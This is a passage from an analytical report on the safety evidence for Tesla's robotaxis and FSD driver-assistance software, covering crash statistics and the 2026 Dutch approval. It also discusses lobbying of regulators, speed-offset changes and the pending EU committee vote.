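In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" covered every serious crash, the true rate could still be as high as one about every 127,000 miles under the 3/n rule. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have a major collision about every 1.3 million miles on urban collector roads, so they would have a 75% chance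 of covering 380,000 miles without one. The taxi record is compatible with software that is as safe as a human driver or several times worse.

The Cybercab, in service since September 2026, has no permanent steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board can take over in the usual way (NHTSA, 2026). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists eight crashes in about two months. Four of them happened in driverless taxi service at no more than about 8 km/h. The two crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*).

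Calculating a crash rate from the eight Cybercab crashes requires knowing how far the cars drove. Eight crashes in 100,000 miles would be one every 12,500 miles, but eight in 2 million miles would be one every 250,000. The Cybercabs' speed also doesn't establish who was at fault, since another driver can hit a slow-moving taxi.

The number isn't comparable with the crash reports from customers' cars either. Goodall notes that NHTSA's 2021 order requires manufacturers to report all known crashes for Level 3 systems and above, but only severe crashes for Level 2. A Cybercab that bumps a parked car at walking speed can therefore appear in the data, while a customer's car that does the same with FSD on would not.

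Humans also still assist the driverless taxis. In NHTSA's crash reports, Motorhead found five cases in which remote operators had intervened. The rate of remote interventions on trips without a crash is as important for taxis as the rate of driver interventions is for customers' cars.

Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that has not yet caused a crash. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition that alleges Tesla's taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos. The agency lists no crashes and has not decided whether to investigate. Zheng's team found that a customer car had similar trouble with school zones in Queensland.

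Waymo, whose driverless taxis operate in 11 US metropolitan areas, publishes more useful crash data. It compares its taxis' crashes with those of human-driven vehicles in the same markets, adjusts for types of roads and neighbourhoods, and counts crashes of the same severity for both. It also works with outside researchers and publishes in peer-reviewed journals. Its conclusions could still be wrong, but other researchers can examine them.

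To compare Tesla's taxis with Waymo's, researchers would need to know each fleet's crashes per mile in the same parts of the same city at similar times of day, and how often remote staff helped.

### What a fair comparison would need

Tesla already records much of the missing information. According to a former employee, two large screens in its Utah office showed miles between FSD interventions, which went "up and down like the stock market". Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA in June to make companies disclose their mileage, number of vehicles, crash severity, road types and operating conditions. They also want companies to report traffic violations and incidents with school buses, pedestrians and cyclists, even when there is no crash.

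A fair comparison of FSD with manual driving would also need the software version, hardware, weather, time of day and driver for each trip. It should include crashes up to 30 seconds after FSD switches off, and all deaths, whether or not an airbag deployed. To compare Teslas with other makes, researchers would need cars of similar age with similar safety features.

Even this would not completely solve the problem of drivers choosing when to use FSD, but a randomised trial could. Tesla could offer free access to randomly chosen owners who don't have FSD, then compare all their crashes, including those that happen while FSD is off, with the crashes of similar owners who received no offer. If FSD prevented some crashes but made drivers less attentive at other times, the trial would measure the combined effect.

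If access to FSD reduced major collisions by a quarter across all of an owner's driving, Tesla would need about 440 million miles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. Tesla has more than three million cars in the US, and they average roughly 10,000 miles a year, so about 175,000 cars in each group could cover that distance in three months.

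## 2026: Europe decides country by country

On 10 April 2026, the RDW approved FSD (Supervised) for Dutch roads, and by early December eleven other EU states had accepted its approval. On 15 December, the EU's Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles (TCMV) may vote on extending the approval to all 27 member states.

### From an exemption to a European approval

The main rule for systems of this kind is UN Regulation 171, which covers "driver control assistance systems". Jakobi writes in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that FSD, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road, does not fully comply with the regulation. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, gave a broader reason in June, saying that current rules did not fully account for a system that handles driving as one integrated process, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for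 Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026).

Article 39 of the EU's approval regulation allows exemptions for such cases if the manufacturer shows that its system is at least as safe as the rules require. Suppose that under one rule drivers must hold the wheel so that they can take over at once. A manufacturer that wants to allow hands-off driving could instead use a camera to check that the driver's hands are free. It would have to show that drivers take over about as quickly and reliably as with their hands on the wheel.

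The procedure has four steps:

1. A national authority examines the system and can grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country.
2. Other member states may recognise that approval for their own roads.
3. The authority asks the European Commission to extend the approval to the whole EU.
4. The member states vote in the TCMV. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

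Other manufacturers took this route before Tesla. Ford obtained an Article 39 approval for BlueCruise, which allows hands-off driving on motorways, and BMW has an approval for hands-off motorway driving with automated lane changes, as the RDW pointed out in April. Tesla's approval also covers cities and rural roads.

### What the RDW tested

The RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. It spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather, and completed more than 1,000 test runs. It also used data from 1.8 million km of driving with FSD in Europe. These figures come from the RDW's June explanation. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) gives the distance as 1.6 million km and mentions more than 400 requirements.

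The RDW compared the test cars with the most recent Teslas that met European safety rules but did not have FSD. The two groups therefore had similar safety equipment, but their drivers may have differed, since test drivers are probably more alert than ordinary owners.

A distance of 1.8 million km is also too short to compare collision rates reliably, so the RDW's conclusion has to rest mainly on its test runs, where inspectors can create dangerous situations that are rare in normal traffic.

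How much the test runs prove depends on how many situations they covered. If the RDW tested 100 situations ten times each and the car passed every run, its failure rate in any one of them could still be as high as about 25%. Testing only 20 of them 50 times each would lower that limit to about 6%, but leave the other 80 untested. The RDW does not appear to have published the number of situations or how often the car failed.

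### "Safer", then "at least as safe"

In April, the RDW wrote that strict driver monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, it described FSD as "at least as safe". The second claim is weaker but closer to what Article 39 requires. The RDW gave no figures for either claim.

Both statements compare FSD with other assistance systems, so they don't establish that it is safer than driving without any assistance system. The RDW's separate claim that FSD contributes to road safety applies only when drivers use it correctly, so a buyer needs to know how many still do after several months.

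### Monthly reports

The approval requires Tesla to take measures against overreliance, including visual, audible and haptic warnings. Tesla must also report safety-critical incidents and submit performance reports at least annually, according to Electrek (2026). The RDW has increased this to once a month for now. If the reports reveal a problem, it can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla.

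Monthly reporting makes a considerable difference for widely used software. By September, European customers were driving about a million km a day with FSD. If an update introduced a fault, they might drive 30 million km before the next monthly report, compared with 365 million km before the next yearly one.

In late November, the RDW said it had not needed to intervene over any relevant incidents since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). This statement, like a similar one in June, doesn't rule out collisions, and the public can't check the RDW's judgement without the reports.

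### Did Tesla mislead or pressure the regulator?

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had sent its disputed US safety statistics to the RDW. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, then refused to pause or reopen the approval, Gore-Langton reported. The RDW denied that Tesla had misled it. It acknowledged using data from Tesla but said it had also tested the system independently, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

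The RDW said it had checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and that its own data experts had reviewed the statistical analysis. The data it described came from European test cars, while the disputed statistics compared American customers' cars with the US average. This answers the specific charge well, but outsiders cannot verify how thorough the checks were.

Reuters later obtained hundreds of pages of correspondence between Tesla and regulators in seven European countries. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the Dutch part. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told the RDW that starting vehicle tests that month was "mission critical for our leadership", and that they would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether it met the date.

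In Europe, manufacturers pay for the authority's work. In April 2025, Tesla objected to a five-month bill of €365,000 and said it would withhold payment until the RDW accounted for every employee's hours. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the regulator might "adjust or reduce the required effort". Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector travelling to witness the tests. The RDW offered to monitor some tests remotely.

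The emails show that Tesla pressed hard and that the RDW made concessions, but not that a required test was skipped. Some of the requests may have been reasonable, since an inspector can watch a simple test by video. The exchange about software updates is more worrying. When Tesla objected to a meeting on the subject, an RDW employee replied that the regulator did not want to "dive too deep in technical details". Updates can change how the network drives after approval, so the regulator has to know how Tesla tests them.

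Tesla also applied public pressure by repeatedly announcing dates when it expected approval. The RDW normally doesn't comment on applications, but it published a response because of public interest and speculation.

### Evidence the public can't see

ETSC, a road-safety organisation in Brussels, has led the opposition. On 16 April, six days after the approval, ETSC sent the RDW nine questions and asked it to publish the evidence for its safety claim. It also asked whether the RDW had tested the system at night and in other member states. Two weeks later, ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) urged the European Commission to make its decisions through an open process.

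The RDW replied in its June explanation that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval, so it can't always release the details. That is a good reason to withhold specifics of Tesla's network or cameras, but a much weaker one for withholding how many test runs the car failed or how long drivers took to regain control, because a competitor could do little with those numbers.

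ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* also objects that the EU leaves the decision on hands-off driving across the continent to "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors". The committee's members represent governments that voters can hold to account, and the German and French transport ministers have announced their positions publicly. But voters need to see the evidence behind those positions to judge them.

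### Speeding by design

In June, Sweden indicated that it might oppose the approval over its main objection, speed limits, according to ETSC (2026). At the time, drivers in Europe could set FSD to exceed the limit by up to 50%, so it could drive at up to 75 km/h on a street with a limit of 50. France, Croatia and road-safety groups raised similar concerns.

Traficom answers such worries by saying that drivers must know the limit, comply with it and pay their own fines. This is the law, but it doesn't explain why an assistance system should offer to drive 50% over the speed limit. A person who speeds in an ordinary car has to keep pressing the accelerator or set the cruise control, whereas one menu choice in FSD could affect the car's speed on every street on the route.

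### Hands off the wheel in towns

ETSC's more basic objection is to hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads. It argued in April that FSD appeared to go beyond even the next amendments to Regulation 171, which ETSC already considered too permissive. The Ford and BMW approvals are for motorways, which have no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic in the same lane, so they are weak evidence of how hands-off driving would work in a town.

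The RDW responds that the car continuously checks whether the driver is watching the road and has their hands available to steer. If the monitoring works, a driver whose hands are off the wheel should lose little time. For example, if reaching for the wheel takes an extra 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres farther before the driver can steer. That could matter when a cyclist swerves, but an attentive driver with no hands on the wheel may react sooner than a distracted driver holding it. The measurements ETSC requested in April would help settle the question.

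Jakobi reports that Tesla has since introduced earlier attention warnings and required drivers to hold the wheel above 130 km/h. The second change will mostly affect driving on German motorways without a speed limit and does not restrict hands-off driving in towns.

### American investigations, European roads

ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), a 12 June letter to transport ministers, asked why their countries should adopt a system that US authorities were investigating over red lights and impaired cameras. It said Dutch drivers had already filmed the system crossing solid lane lines. It cited the US National Transportation Safety Board, which on 31 March had linked overreliance on driver assistance to two fatal crashes.

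The RDW had said in April that the American and European versions of FSD are "NOT comparable" because they differ in software and functions. If so, a crash in Texas doesn't prove that the European version has the same fault. By the same reasoning, the North American collision statistics that Tesla included in its European submission aren't good evidence that FSD is safe in Europe. The RDW's own comparison avoids this problem because it used data from cars driven in Europe. Each fault found in the US investigations is better judged by whether the two versions share the part of the system that caused it. Both use cameras alone, for instance, so the US findings on sun glare are probably relevant in Europe too.

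Finally, ETSC asked the ministers who would investigate a serious crash. Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB or NHTSA, and a fault in the software could affect every car that runs it. ETSC therefore wants independent investigators to treat such crashes more like aviation accidents and to publish what they learn. At a meeting of the EU's Motor Vehicle Working Group on 1 July, the RDW said that if a problem occurred in a country that had recognised its approval, it would contact that country's authorities to discuss it. This gives the authorities a way to share information, but it does not create an independent investigator, and the RDW would be helping to assess a system it had approved itself.

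### Which states have recognised the approval

Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). The table shows the order as far as it is known from public reports.

| Member state | Date in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 10 April | 1 |
| Lithuania | By 29 May | 2 |
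| Estonia | By 29 May | 3 |
| Belgium and Denmark | 10 June | 5 |
| Croatia and three other states | Between 12 June and October | 9 |
| Latvia | October | 10 |
| Finland | 10 November | 11 |
| Italy | Between 10 and 25 November | 12 |

Greece is probably one of the three unnamed states, because in May it was already preparing to recognise the approval. Slovakia may be another, since Reuters photographed a ride with the system in Bratislava on 23 October.

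Published country counts differ mainly because the number rose quickly in the autumn. Lambert counted eight countries on 8 October, and other reports from that month gave nine and then ten. 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) names Latvia as the tenth and notes that the RDW informed nine other states of a change to the system, which also makes ten with the Netherlands. Finland and Italy brought the total to 12. Some reports give 11 because they count only the countries that followed the Netherlands.

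A country that recognises the approval does not have to repeat the Dutch tests. Some countries did their own checks. Belgium's Flemish authorities did theirs before the Brussels test found that the car misread local speed limits. In Denmark, the motoring association FDM said its assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour, but the road authority gave provisional approval anyway. FDM's finding does not show how often the error occurs, and the authority may have judged that drivers could correct it.

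Finland recognised FSD in November, just before winter. Traficom warned that snow, slush and road grime can interfere with the system, and said the timing gave drivers a chance to learn how it works before the most difficult conditions. The timing also means that Finnish customers will be among the first in Europe to find out how well FSD works in a long winter.

### Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

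Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are outside the EU and have no vote in the TCMV. None of them was among the 18 markets where customers could use the system in October.

Norway generally applies EU vehicle rules through the European Economic Area, so an EU approval would probably make approval possible there. Reuters reported earlier in 2026 that Norwegian regulators, like those in Sweden, Finland and Denmark, had reservations about the system's name, speed limits and icy roads. Switzerland has taken part in the technical discussions, and in July a Swiss representative asked the RDW whether it would analyse monitoring data for countries that adopt its approval.

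The United Kingdom has had its own approval system since it left the EU, so a vote in Brussels would not by itself allow drivers in Great Britain to use FSD. Tesla would also need a version for driving on the left under British rules. Its experience in Australia and New Zealand should help, but a network trained on Australian signs and junctions would still need a lot of training on British ones.

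### The autumn bargain

Tesla had collected approvals mostly from smaller countries, which could not give it the 65% of the EU's population it needed. Germany, with almost a fifth of that population, had not recognised the Dutch approval. Its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, met Tesla in September to discuss technical details and liability. They agreed that the system may drive no more than 10% above the speed limit, and Tesla offered to change the system's name, which the ministry considered misleading. On 6 October, Bilger said that Germany would push for fast approval across the EU (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*).

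By 10 October, the name Tesla Assisted Driving had appeared on Tesla's Dutch and other European websites, as Nieuws.nl's *Tesla wijzigt naam rijassistent na kritiek* (2026) reports. On 3 November, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026), the RDW approved the changes Tesla had requested to the system itself. These changes apply to cars with HW4.

| | Before | After |
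|---|---|---|
| Name in the car and manual | FSD (Supervised) | Tesla Assisted Driving |
| Highest speed offset | 50% | 10% |
| Offset when the car starts | Could carry over from the last trip | Resets to 0% |
| Other speed-related functions | Could be on by default | Off by default |

The lower offset removes a real danger. With a limit of 50 km/h, the highest speed a driver can select falls from 75 to 55 km/h. If the driver starts braking after 1.5 seconds, at 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance falls from about 62 metres to 40. The reset also means drivers have to choose to speed on every trip, rather than speeding because they forgot about an earlier setting.

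But the offset applies to the limit the car has detected. If the car mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h road, as it often did in Brussels, an offset of 10% still allows 55 km/h, which is 83% over the real limit. The Belgian testers had set the offset to zero, and the car still exceeded the limit. To solve that problem, Tesla has to improve how the software reads and remembers signs.

Germany obtained a clearer name and a stricter setting, but the network that drives the car remained the same. The RDW found that these changes would not adversely affect how the system works or how the car drives, so it did not need to amend the approval.

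The agreement nevertheless helped Tesla politically. Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, said he supported EU-wide approval after speaking with Musk, and Italy recognised the Dutch approval in November. France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, rejected the system in July, and in September the French government said it would do its own tests. On 4 December, Tabarot announced that France would vote in favour.

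Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) says Tesla tightened driver monitoring and lowered the speed offset because of pressure from France, Germany and other countries. France has also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads and a quick response to driver feedback. It is unclear what the French tests found, so outsiders can't tell whether France changed its mind because of new evidence, Tesla's concessions or politics.

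### The vote on 15 December

The TCMV had discussed the Dutch request at two earlier meetings without voting. Its next meeting moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to the 15th. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the draft agenda lists the request "with possible vote", the first time the agenda has mentioned a vote. The committee could still postpone the decision.

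Further changes may also be needed first. The Commission is preparing a draft decision, and Jakobi reports that, according to a Commission letter, everyone involved believes technical changes are still necessary to resolve safety concerns before an EU-wide release. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, but it is unclear whether that list covers everything the Commission had in mind. On 3 December, Musk told shareholders that he expected approval that month.

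According to Faisal, the 12 states that have approved the system have about 28.7% of the EU's population. The table adds Germany and France and assumes that every country that has recognised the approval also votes for it.

| Votes in favour | States | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 states with national approvals | 12 | 28.7% |
| With Germany | 13 | About 47% |
| With Germany and France | 14 | About 62% |
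| Needed for approval | 15 | 65% |

Tesla therefore seems to be just short of the majority it needs. Spain, Poland or Romania alone could supply both the fifteenth vote and the missing population. Without any of them, Tesla would probably need two or more smaller countries. Before France changed its position, Tesla would have needed, for example, both Spain and Poland.

National recognition also makes a yes vote more likely because governments are then deciding whether their own drivers can keep a system they already use. A rejection would affect more than 100,000 European users, some of whom subscribed after their government had told them the system was acceptable. This is one reason ETSC urged countries to wait for evidence from Dutch roads before recognising the approval.

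| Result on 15 December | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The committee approves | The approval applies throughout the EU about three weeks later, in early January 2027 |
| The committee rejects | The existing national approvals lapse after six months |
| The committee does not vote | The national approvals remain valid, other countries can still join, and the decision may slip into 2027 |

Approval would allow Tesla to offer the system in every member state, but would not require it to do so. *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE* (Loupia, 2026) notes that Tesla would choose when to activate it in France and on which cars. Owners of HW3 cars would probably gain nothing at first, since the approved system runs on HW4.

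Bilger has said that if the EU can't agree, Germany will look at what it can do alone. That would be much harder after a rejection than after a delay. If the committee only postpones its vote, Germany can still recognise the Dutch approval, as 11 other countries have done. After a rejection, that approval would soon expire.
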